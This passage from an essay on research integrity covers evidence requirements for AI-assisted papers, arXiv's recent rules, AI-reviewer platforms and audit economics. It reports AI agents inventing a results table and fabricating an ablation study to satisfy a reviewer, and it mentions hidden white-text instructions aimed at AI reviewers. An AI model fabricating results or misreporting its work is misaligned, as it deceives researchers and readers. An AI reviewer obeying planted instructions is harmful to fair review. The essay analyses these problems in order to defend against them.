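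A historian can give the archive, box and page for every document, with a photograph of the important passages and the original wording beside any translation. A checker can ask the archive for scans of five documents chosen at random. The scans would expose an invented letter or an altered quotation, but if the historian reads a letter as sarcastic, other historians would still have to argue about whether that reading is right.

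An anthropologist doing ethnography can keep dated field notes, recordings people agreed to, and a record of where they stayed and who gave permission. Publishing the notes could expose people who spoke in confidence, so one trusted reader could examine them privately. Anthropologists also practise reflexivity, which means describing their own circumstances and commitments so that readers can judge how these shaped the account. A reflexive passage is useful to readers, but it is poor evidence that the fieldwork took place because an AI agent can easily imitate one.

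A theoretical economist or physicist may have no data. The evidence is then the full derivation, a list of its assumptions, and the source of any borrowed result. The proof assistant Lean can check the mathematics if the necessary definitions exist. This evidence supports the claim that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but the claim that the assumptions describe a real market or star needs separate evidence.

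When an event will not happen again, separate records of it can partly replace repetition. As they passed Saturn, both Voyager spacecraft picked up bursts of radio waves that later research traced to lightning storms in the planet's atmosphere. Scientists had at first wrongly attributed the bursts to electric discharges in Saturn's rings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the case to illustrate good practice, because the scientists had ruled out faulty transmission, dust and lightning, and both spacecraft had detected the bursts. The two records supported the claim that the bursts were real, but gave much less support to the claim that they came from the rings.

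Requiring traceable sources burdens these fields as well. Data & Society warns that research designed around AI may favour questions with plenty of numerical data over qualitative and exploratory ones. Evidence requirements could strengthen this tendency if a historian has to do two weeks of paperwork where a programmer attaches a log. A journal can limit the burden by asking for full records only for the passages the argument depends on, and checking a few of them.

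### Papers that span fields

AI makes it easier for one team to work in several fields, including some that nobody on the team knows well. A hypothetical paper studies the plague of 1665 in an English town. An AI system reads the burial registers, a statistical model compares the deaths with those in normal years, and a laboratory finds DNA from the plague bacterium in teeth from the churchyard. The abstract concludes that plague killed 30% of the town.

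If the journal sends the whole paper to a geneticist, the registers may not be checked seriously. It is better to split the paper between three specialists, so that each part can meet its own field's criterion: scans of the register pages, code that reproduces the estimate, and controls for laboratory contamination. But all three parts could pass and still leave the conclusion unsupported. The teeth show that the bacterium was in the town, and the registers show that more people died than usual. Neither shows that plague caused all the extra deaths, because typhus or hunger may have caused some of them.

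When a result combines parts from three fields, no specialist is responsible for the links between them. An editor can assign one person to read only those links and list what each assumes. If the conclusion depends on all three parts, and each has an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is 73%, without counting possible errors in the links.

The fields may also disagree about what is good enough. A computer scientist may accept a program that reads 98% of the words correctly. A historian may object that the mistakes are probably concentrated in the worst weeks of the epidemic, when a tired clerk wrote badly, and that the result depends on those weeks. The stricter criterion should usually apply to whatever the conclusion depends on most, so the program would have to be accurate on the pages from those weeks.

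### Trying a criterion out first

Physicists do not trust a new spectrometer until it has measured something they already know. They point it at hydrogen, for example, and see whether the familiar lines appear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a companion test, in which they look for a flaw that ought to be there. If they have mixed a sample with oil, the spectrum of the oil should show up too. A journal can test a criterion the same way, on papers it knows to be sound and papers it knows to be unsound:

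1. **Write a draft.** Include the evidence object, the pass mark and the licensed claim, and put a date on it.
2. **Collect sound papers.** Choose results that other teams have confirmed, and include some strange ones, because unusual but genuine work is the most likely to suffer a false rejection.
3. **Collect unsound papers.** Use retracted papers whose faults are well understood, and sound papers into which somebody has planted a fault. Include recent AI-generated papers, since older frauds may be easier to recognise.
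4. **Hide the answers.** Mix the papers, remove the names, and have at least two checkers apply the criterion separately. If a checker is an AI model, use papers it could not have seen in training.
5. **Count the two kinds of error separately.** A single accuracy figure can hide a criterion that passes nearly everything. Record how long each check took as well.
6. **Read every mistake.** Find out whether the cause was an unwritten rule, a real dispute, a badly chosen cut-off or a paper that the criterion does not fit.
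7. **Attack it.** Ask a person with a current AI agent to get a paper through without doing the research.
8. **Revise it and test it again.** Use papers that nobody looked at in the first round, just as machine learning researchers keep a separate test set.
9. **Run it silently.** Apply it to real submissions for a few months without letting it affect any decision.

The number of papers in the pilot matters more than people tend to expect. If the pilot includes 100 sound papers and the criterion wrongly fails five of them, the true rate of false rejections could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6% to 11%. If 2% of submissions are fabricated and the criterion catches 90% of those, the share of flags that are correct could then be anywhere from 14% to 53%, and the journal would not know whether the criterion was useful. Even if the criterion fails none of the 100, the true rate of false rejections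 could still be about 3%. To be fairly confident that it is below 1%, the journal needs about 300 sound papers with no false rejections.

Collins's objection to calibration applies here too, because planted faults are only stand-ins for natural ones, so the pilot also needs real retracted papers. In a very new field, there may be no papers that everyone agrees are sound. In that case, the journal can learn only whether the criterion catches planted faults, and it should treat the criterion as advisory until the field has settled results to test it on.

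The silent run gives the journal one more useful number. If the pilot's error rates hold for real submissions, the share that is really unsound is roughly

(share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

In the publisher's example, the estimated unsound share is (6.7% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%), or 2%. If the share flagged later rose to 12%, the formula would put the unsound share at about 8%. But the rise might instead come from honest authors using a new tool that triggers the check. Rerunning the check on the original sound papers would not reveal this, because none of their authors used the tool. The journal therefore has to add recent sound papers to the test set every year.

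## Who applies the requirements and what follows from failing them

Even if a criterion did well in a pilot, someone has to apply it to new papers and decide what happens to those that fail. Existing rules on AI in research offer little guidance on this, because most concern what authors say about their tools or who is responsible for mistakes.

### Disclosure, responsibility and evidence

Recall the postdoctoral researcher whose agent filled a results table with invented values after a crash. The outcome depends on which kind of rule the journal has:

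| Kind of rule | What the author must do | What happens to the invented table |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | State which AI tools they used and for what | The paper passes if it mentions the agent |
| Responsibility | Answer for everything in the paper, however they produced it | The paper passes, and the researcher takes the blame if somebody finds out |
| Evidence | Supply the records behind each result | The paper fails, because no log contains the values |

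The most ambitious disclosure rule is still a draft. *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure* (Weaver, McNeice and colleagues, 2026) sets out a proposal linked to the 2026 World Conference on Research Integrity, which was open for consultation from July to October. Authors would disclose any use of AI that "substantively shapes or replaces human judgement" or otherwise substantively influences the research or its reporting. They would decide what to disclose by asking whether another specialist would reasonably need to know about it. Spell-checking would not need to be disclosed, but many small uses together might. The draft sorts uses into 18 tasks, from generating ideas to editing the reference list.

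The consultation also asks whether authors with nothing to disclose should have to say so. At present, silence could mean that they used no AI, used it trivially, hid it or never thought about it. A compulsory statement would remove the ambiguity, though authors could still lie.

Weaver and colleagues address evidence only by asking how desirable it is for authors to state whether they kept prompts, logs or audit trails, and who may see them. Even if everyone answered "essential", authors would only have to say whether a log existed. GAMER, the guideline for medical research that *BMJ Evidence-Based Medicine* published in December 2025, is also a reporting rule. It covers, for example, which tool the authors used, what they used it for and how they checked its output.

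Disclosure rules have worked badly so far. *Rethinking Publication* (Lu, Karanjai and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 75,000 papers published since 2023, in which about 0.1% disclosed any use of AI, although 70% of journals required disclosure. Many of the papers may have had no AI use to disclose, but it is hard to believe that this was true of 99.9% of them. Lu and colleagues blame the incentives, since an author who discloses risks stigma and gains nothing.

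Rules about responsibility are also common. The National Science Foundation's definition of misconduct covers what a person does through an AI tool, and the Leiden Declaration keeps responsibility for mathematics with people. The preprint server arXiv holds authors responsible for a paper's contents "irrespective of how the contents were generated" (quoted in FlowingData, 2026).

None of these texts requires authors to submit an execution log, a formal proof or raw data specifically because an AI system did the work. Luo and colleagues only recommend that logs and code from AI research systems be provided. The established evidence rules, such as the requests for patient-level data at *Anaesthesia* and the checkCIF reports in crystallography, are mostly older and apply to everyone.

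### What arXiv has tried

Researchers in physics, mathematics and computer science use arXiv to share papers before peer review. Volunteer moderators look at each submission but do not referee it. In a year, arXiv has introduced or tightened four rules:

| Date | Rule |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Review articles and position papers in computer science need prior peer review |
| January 2026 | New authors need an endorsement from an established author, where an academic email address used to be enough |
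| May 2026 | Authors who submit unchecked AI output face a one-year ban |
| October 2026 | Each person may submit two papers a month and have three under consideration at once |

The first rule, announced in arXiv's *Attention Authors* (2025), requires a paper to "complete successful peer review" and be accepted by a journal or conference before it is submitted to arXiv. Authors must attach proof. 404 Media quotes arXiv as saying that AI had made papers fast and easy to write, especially those with no new results. arXiv presented the change as stricter enforcement of existing policy. The rule leaves the decision to the journal's or conference's referees, who may have seen only the text.

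The May ban applies only when there is "incontrovertible evidence" that authors did not check what a language model had written. Examples include invented references and leftover chatbot comments, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who announced the policy, argued that a paper containing such evidence cannot be trusted at all. The Next Web reports that authors may still use AI for drafting, editing and analysis.

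Dietterich said that after the one-year ban, arXiv would take an author's papers only once a reputable peer-reviewed venue had accepted them. The terms sounded milder by July, when Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that this condition would apply in "a number of cases" and typically end after three such papers. arXiv finds suspect papers through a detection algorithm and reader complaints.

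Dietterich's inference goes too far, because the experiments may be sound even if the references are not. The ban is easier to defend as a penalty for signing a paper without reading it. A more serious weakness is that authors can easily remove the signs the ban relies on. An agent that looks up its references will leave no invented ones, even if it also reports an experiment that never ran. The ban may therefore catch fewer people each year without the research improving.

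Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, doubts that arXiv can enforce the ban. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), he cites an estimate that thousands of papers with invented references will appear on arXiv every year. arXiv's staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals. If they pursued only a few cases, the risk of punishment would be too low to deter anyone.

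This may be more a matter of funding than of feasibility. If there are 3,000 cases a year and each takes two hours, including any appeal, the total is 6,000 hours, or between three and four full-time jobs. But Richardson's objection is stronger for falsified data, because nobody can settle such a case by looking up a reference.

Natalie Khalil, who founded a company that sells AI help with peer review, told Nature that banned researchers will post their work elsewhere. Dietterich replied that this is no reason for arXiv to accept that work, and that platforms need to cooperate.

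The October cap directly limits the number of submissions. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) calls it a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation. Submissions had doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and generated almost 9,000 support tickets that month. According to Gault (2026), Dietterich said that a fairly small share of authors was taking up much of the moderators' time with poor papers.

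In the cap's first month, submissions rose again, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4% more than in September, compared with average growth of about 3% a month over the previous two years. One month is too short to judge the policy, but growth shows no sign of slowing yet. The cap applies only to whoever submits the paper, so telescoper (2026), an astronomy blog, expects large teams to take turns submitting.

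Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap ties the amount of science on record to the time volunteers can spare, and that even rejected papers count towards an author's limit of two. The criticism is fair, because the cap makes a careful researcher with three good papers wait but lets a careless one submit two bad ones. An automatic check that every reference exists would at least select for something related to quality.

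### Judging the result apart from its author

Lu and colleagues argue that publication has always certified two things at once: that the result holds and that a person produced it. They propose to certify these separately. In the first layer, reviewers judge the quality of the work, whoever or whatever did it. In the second, they grade the contribution by whether the best available AI system could have made it at the time:

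| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | An AI system could have produced the work from the existing literature | A catalogue comparing gene activity in mice and people with inflammatory diseases |
| B | The work needed human judgement at identifiable points | Realising that an apparent difference between the species may come from different proportions of blood cells |
| C | The work needed an idea that contradicted the field's consensus | The Transformer, a design for language models that dropped a component most researchers thought essential |

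A large replication study could earn an A and still be very valuable, so an A is not a criticism. Each field's editors would choose a set of problems, and an independent body would run the best AI systems on them, perhaps every quarter, to give reviewers something to compare with. Journals would publish the best results in slots reserved for openly automated research. Anyone who doubted a C could challenge it by having an AI system attempt the same work from the literature available at the time.

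The challenge would be hard to run fairly. A newer model may have been trained on the disputed paper, and an older one may no longer be available. One failed attempt also proves little. If a system had a 30% chance of finding the idea on each try, a single try would fail 70% of the time, but ten tries would all fail only about 3% of the time.

A bigger problem is that Lu and colleagues leave the first layer "unchanged from current practice", so referees who read only the text would still pass an experiment that never took place. The proposal's trial does not test this, because Lu and colleagues used two invented submissions and assumed that their methods were sound. An evidence requirement would address this, and the grades could then help with decisions about prizes and promotion, where it matters who had the idea.

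### Platforms with AI reviewers

Two newer platforms accept papers by AI systems and have other AI systems review them. *aiXiv* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a site that publishes a paper if at least three of five AI reviewers vote for it. Reviewers assess the method, novelty, clarity and feasibility, and can search the scientific literature. The standard for papers is roughly that of a conference workshop. Before review, software checks each paper for hidden instructions to the reviewers, such as a request for a favourable verdict in white text on a white page.

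*An AI-Driven Open-Access Platform for Human and AI Scientists* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents AiraXiv, where AI reviews are advisory. Authors decide when to publish, and readers decide what to trust. A 2025 conference on AI scientists used the platform but selected which papers to accept, with three AI reviews of each paper and a final decision by a human expert. The experts accepted 26 of 82 AI-generated papers (32%) and 16 of 32 human-written ones (50%).

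The AI reviews took about ten hours on average. When the experts accepted one paper and rejected another, the accepted paper had the higher AI score about 78% of the time. The scores could help an editor decide what to read first, but they match the experts' decisions too weakly to justify rejecting papers automatically. If the experts saw the scores before deciding, the match is also weaker evidence that the scores are reliable.

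Reviewers on both platforms compare a manuscript with the literature. The platforms' published procedures do not require them to rerun the code or trace the data, so the reviews offer little protection against a well-written fabrication. Revision could make this problem worse. Pan and colleagues took the generally higher AI scores of resubmitted papers as a sign of improvement, but scores also rose in Miyai and colleagues' study when an agent answered a reviewer's complaint by inventing an ablation study.

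### Why keep a channel that nobody referees

If AI-written papers flood preprint servers, the servers could stop accepting unreviewed work. In *AI-Augmented Research*, Kuhle (2026) argues against this using an economic model of whose work gets read.

Each author in the model has a reputation ρ, the probability that a paper by that author is correct. A reader can ignore the paper, trust it, or check it, which takes effort c. Using a correct result is worth V, and using a wrong one does damage D. Checking is better than ignoring if ρV exceeds c, and better than trusting if (1 − ρ)D exceeds c. Readers therefore ignore authors with low reputations, check those in the middle and trust those at the top.

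As writing gets cheaper, more papers compete for the same attention, and the cost of checking each one rises. If a wrong result does twice as much damage as a correct one does good (V = 1 and D = 2), the reader's choice depends on the author's reputation like this:

| Cost of checking | Ignored | Checked | Trusted without a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Below 10% | 10% to 95% | Above 95% |
| 0.3 | Below 30% | 30% to 85% | Above 85% |
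| 0.6 | Below 60% | 60% to 70% | Above 70% |
| 0.67 or more | Below 67% | Nobody | Above 67% |

In the last row, reputation decides everything. Kuhle cites an experiment that suggests how unfair this could be. When a paper listed only its Nobel-winning author, 23% of referees recommended rejection, compared with 65% when it listed only a junior co-author.

Readers will start checking unknown authors' work again if AI reduces the effort of checking by a larger proportion than the effort of writing. This is a more exact statement of Ma's argument about the ratio between the two.

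Readers short of time may ask an AI for a summary instead. In the model, the summary reports whatever most papers conclude. Suppose careful papers are right 80% of the time, and a share s of all papers simply repeats one AI's answer. If that answer is wrong, only 0.8 × (1 − s) of the papers are right. They remain a majority as long as s is below 37.5%. For careful papers that are right with probability q, the limit is

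s < 1 − 1/(2q)

Now suppose that an AI also referees the papers, accepting all those that agree with its own answer and a fraction r of those that disagree. The limit becomes

s < 1 − 1/(q(1 + r))

If the AI accepts half the dissenting papers, the limit falls from 37.5% to about 17%. If it accepts fewer than a quarter, the summary repeats the AI's mistake even when no author has used AI, because the AI referee has rejected most of the papers that could correct it. Kuhle proposes letting summaries draw on an unrefereed preprint server, which restores the 37.5% limit but doesn't help once that limit is exceeded.

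AI need not perform as badly as it does in the model. A good summary would weigh the evidence instead of counting papers, and a good AI referee would sometimes recognise that a dissenting paper was right. An evidence requirement would help, because whether a paper passed would depend on its records and not on its conclusion.

Kuhle also criticises arXiv's October 2025 rule for applying referees' judgments to a channel meant for unrefereed work. This objection is good for position papers, which often argue against the consensus, but weaker for review articles, since most of them summarise other people's findings and add no independent result.

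A preprint server can accept papers without requiring evidence and still help readers by labelling each paper with the evidence supplied, such as "logs deposited, not checked". Journals should require the evidence, because publication in a journal implies that a paper has passed review.

### Which papers to check, and when

Looking up references and matching numbers to files take so little effort that a journal can do both for every submission. Checks that take much more effort, such as a full rerun or a visit to a hospital, are better suited to a random sample of papers, plus any paper that doctors or policymakers will soon act on.

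Suppose a journal audits 5% of its papers at random and each audit has a 90% chance of exposing a fabrication. Someone who submits one fabricated paper has a 4.5% chance of being caught. Someone who submits 20 has a 60% chance, and a paper mill that submits 100 is almost certain to have at least one exposed. Random audits therefore work best against people who submit many fabricated papers, provided that one failure leads the journal to check the author's other papers. Paper mills sell to many authors, so the journal would also need to look for files or wording shared across papers.

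Sampling is a weaker deterrent against a single fabrication. With a 4.5% risk of getting caught, a purely self-interested author would be deterred only if the harm from getting caught were about 21 times the benefit of the paper. Auditing 20% of papers would lower that ratio to about five, so a journal could deter the author with a much milder penalty.

A random sample also lets auditors estimate how common the problem is, which they cannot do by auditing only suspicious papers. If six of 300 randomly chosen papers fail, the true rate is probably between about 1% and 4%.

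Checking results before publication stops others from relying on bad ones, but delays good ones. Checking afterwards avoids the delay, but only works if somebody has to act on the findings. Publishers had left nearly all the papers in the *Lancet* audit uncorrected. A sensible compromise is to require every author to deposit the evidence at submission, and to choose papers for audit after provisional acceptance. The deposit must come first because an author who learns of the audit before depositing could have an agent produce the missing files.

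### Who pays and who decides

If an audit costs $500, a journal with 10,000 submissions would pay $5 million to audit them all, or $250,000 to audit 5%. If it accepts a quarter of the submissions and audits 5% of the accepted papers, it would pay $62,500, or $25 per published paper.

Authors could pay for the check, but they should not choose the checker, because a checker they chose would have a reason to please them. A fee for every submission would discourage people who send in many worthless papers, but it would also discourage researchers with little money. A deposit that the journal returns when the evidence is complete would be fairer, though some researchers could not afford the deposit either.

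Funders are better able to pay. One per cent of a $500,000 grant would cover ten such audits, and the funder has an interest in knowing whether the work it paid for took place. It could also withhold the final payment until all the evidence is deposited, whether or not the results were positive.

A committee from the field knows the unwritten rules and can tell a strange result from a suspicious one, but its members may be friends or rivals of the author. A body that serves many fields is more independent and can share software and staff, but it may apply a rule where it makes no sense. Lu and colleagues' plan for their benchmark suggests a good division of labour, in which specialists set the standard and an independent body runs the tests. For evidence requirements, the committee would write the acceptance criterion, and the independent body would run the checks and publish the error rates.

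Volunteers can also do the checking, as they did in 2023 when they formalized the proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture in Lean. But few papers attract that much interest, so a journal cannot rely on volunteers.

### Penalties and appeals

A penalty should reflect what the check has shown. A missing file does not show fraud, and even a good automatic check may flag more sound papers than fabricated ones. The consequences could rise in steps:

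| What the check finds | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Some evidence is missing | The author has a month to supply it or make a weaker claim |
| The evidence does not support the claim | The journal rejects the paper or limits the claim |
| The same author repeatedly submits without evidence | The journal audits all of that author's papers for a year |
| Somebody forged a record | The journal rejects the paper and refers the case to the author's institution |

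Only the last case, a false record, could be misconduct. The institution has investigative powers that a journal lacks, but it still has to find out whether a person or an agent made the record.

An author who appeals should learn which criterion the paper failed and see the evidence for that decision. Someone who took no part in the first decision should hear the appeal within a fixed time. If the dispute is about the facts, a second checker can repeat the test. If the author thinks the criterion does not suit the research, the field committee should decide, and it can also change the criterion for later papers.

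Co-authored papers are harder to handle. arXiv typically holds all co-authors jointly responsible if they agreed to be listed on the paper. This gives each of them a reason to read it, but a statistician may be unable to judge a colleague's microscope images. For teams of thousands, arXiv relies on the team to find and discipline whoever posted the paper without permission. A similar rule for smaller teams could be that everyone loses the paper but only those responsible for the faulty part are banned.

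### Researchers with little money

A small university may be unable to afford sixteen training runs, a second laboratory or ten years of image storage, even if a rich one could do so easily. Rules that seem free to follow can also favour insiders. For example, a newcomer without contacts may struggle to find an endorser for arXiv. When arXiv stopped taking unreviewed position papers, the Stanford Digital Repository offered Stanford authors a place to post theirs and an immediate DOI, a permanent identifier that other researchers can cite. Authors without access to such a repository have fewer places to post their papers.

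But having no evidence requirement can also be unfair. In Kuhle's model, readers don't read an author with a 40% reputation when the cost of a check is 0.6. If that author supplies files that halve the cost to 0.3, readers will check the paper. Good evidence therefore helps unknown authors most, as long as they have the means to produce it.

A journal can reduce the burden by asking first for records that already exist, such as logs and raw files, and by providing free storage. It can also offer a few free reruns to authors without computing facilities. An author who still cannot provide the evidence should be able to publish a weaker claim. Lowering the standard for the original claim would hurt these authors, because readers would soon learn to distrust papers from poorer institutions.

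### One rule for AI-assisted work or for all work

There is a case for stricter rules on AI-assisted work alone. Agents can produce false results in large numbers, and their environments can automatically record every command with almost no extra work. A chemist who works by hand would have to spend time creating such a record.

However, a rule for AI-assisted work applies only to authors who admit to using AI. Honest authors would face extra checks that others could avoid by not disclosing their AI use, and the 0.1% disclosure rate suggests that many would. The journal would also have to decide whether an afternoon of AI help with code made a project AI-assisted. And people fabricated data long before language models existed, as *Anaesthesia* found when it asked for spreadsheets.

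It is better to require the same basic evidence for the same claim, whether a person or an AI did the work. A reported benchmark score needs code and a log, and a clinical trial needs patient records. Extra requirements can then depend on how the author produced the result. If an agent chose which analyses to run, for example, the author should also supply its full transcript. Authors might conceal the agent's role to avoid this, but they would still have to supply the basic evidence, so they would gain much less by lying.
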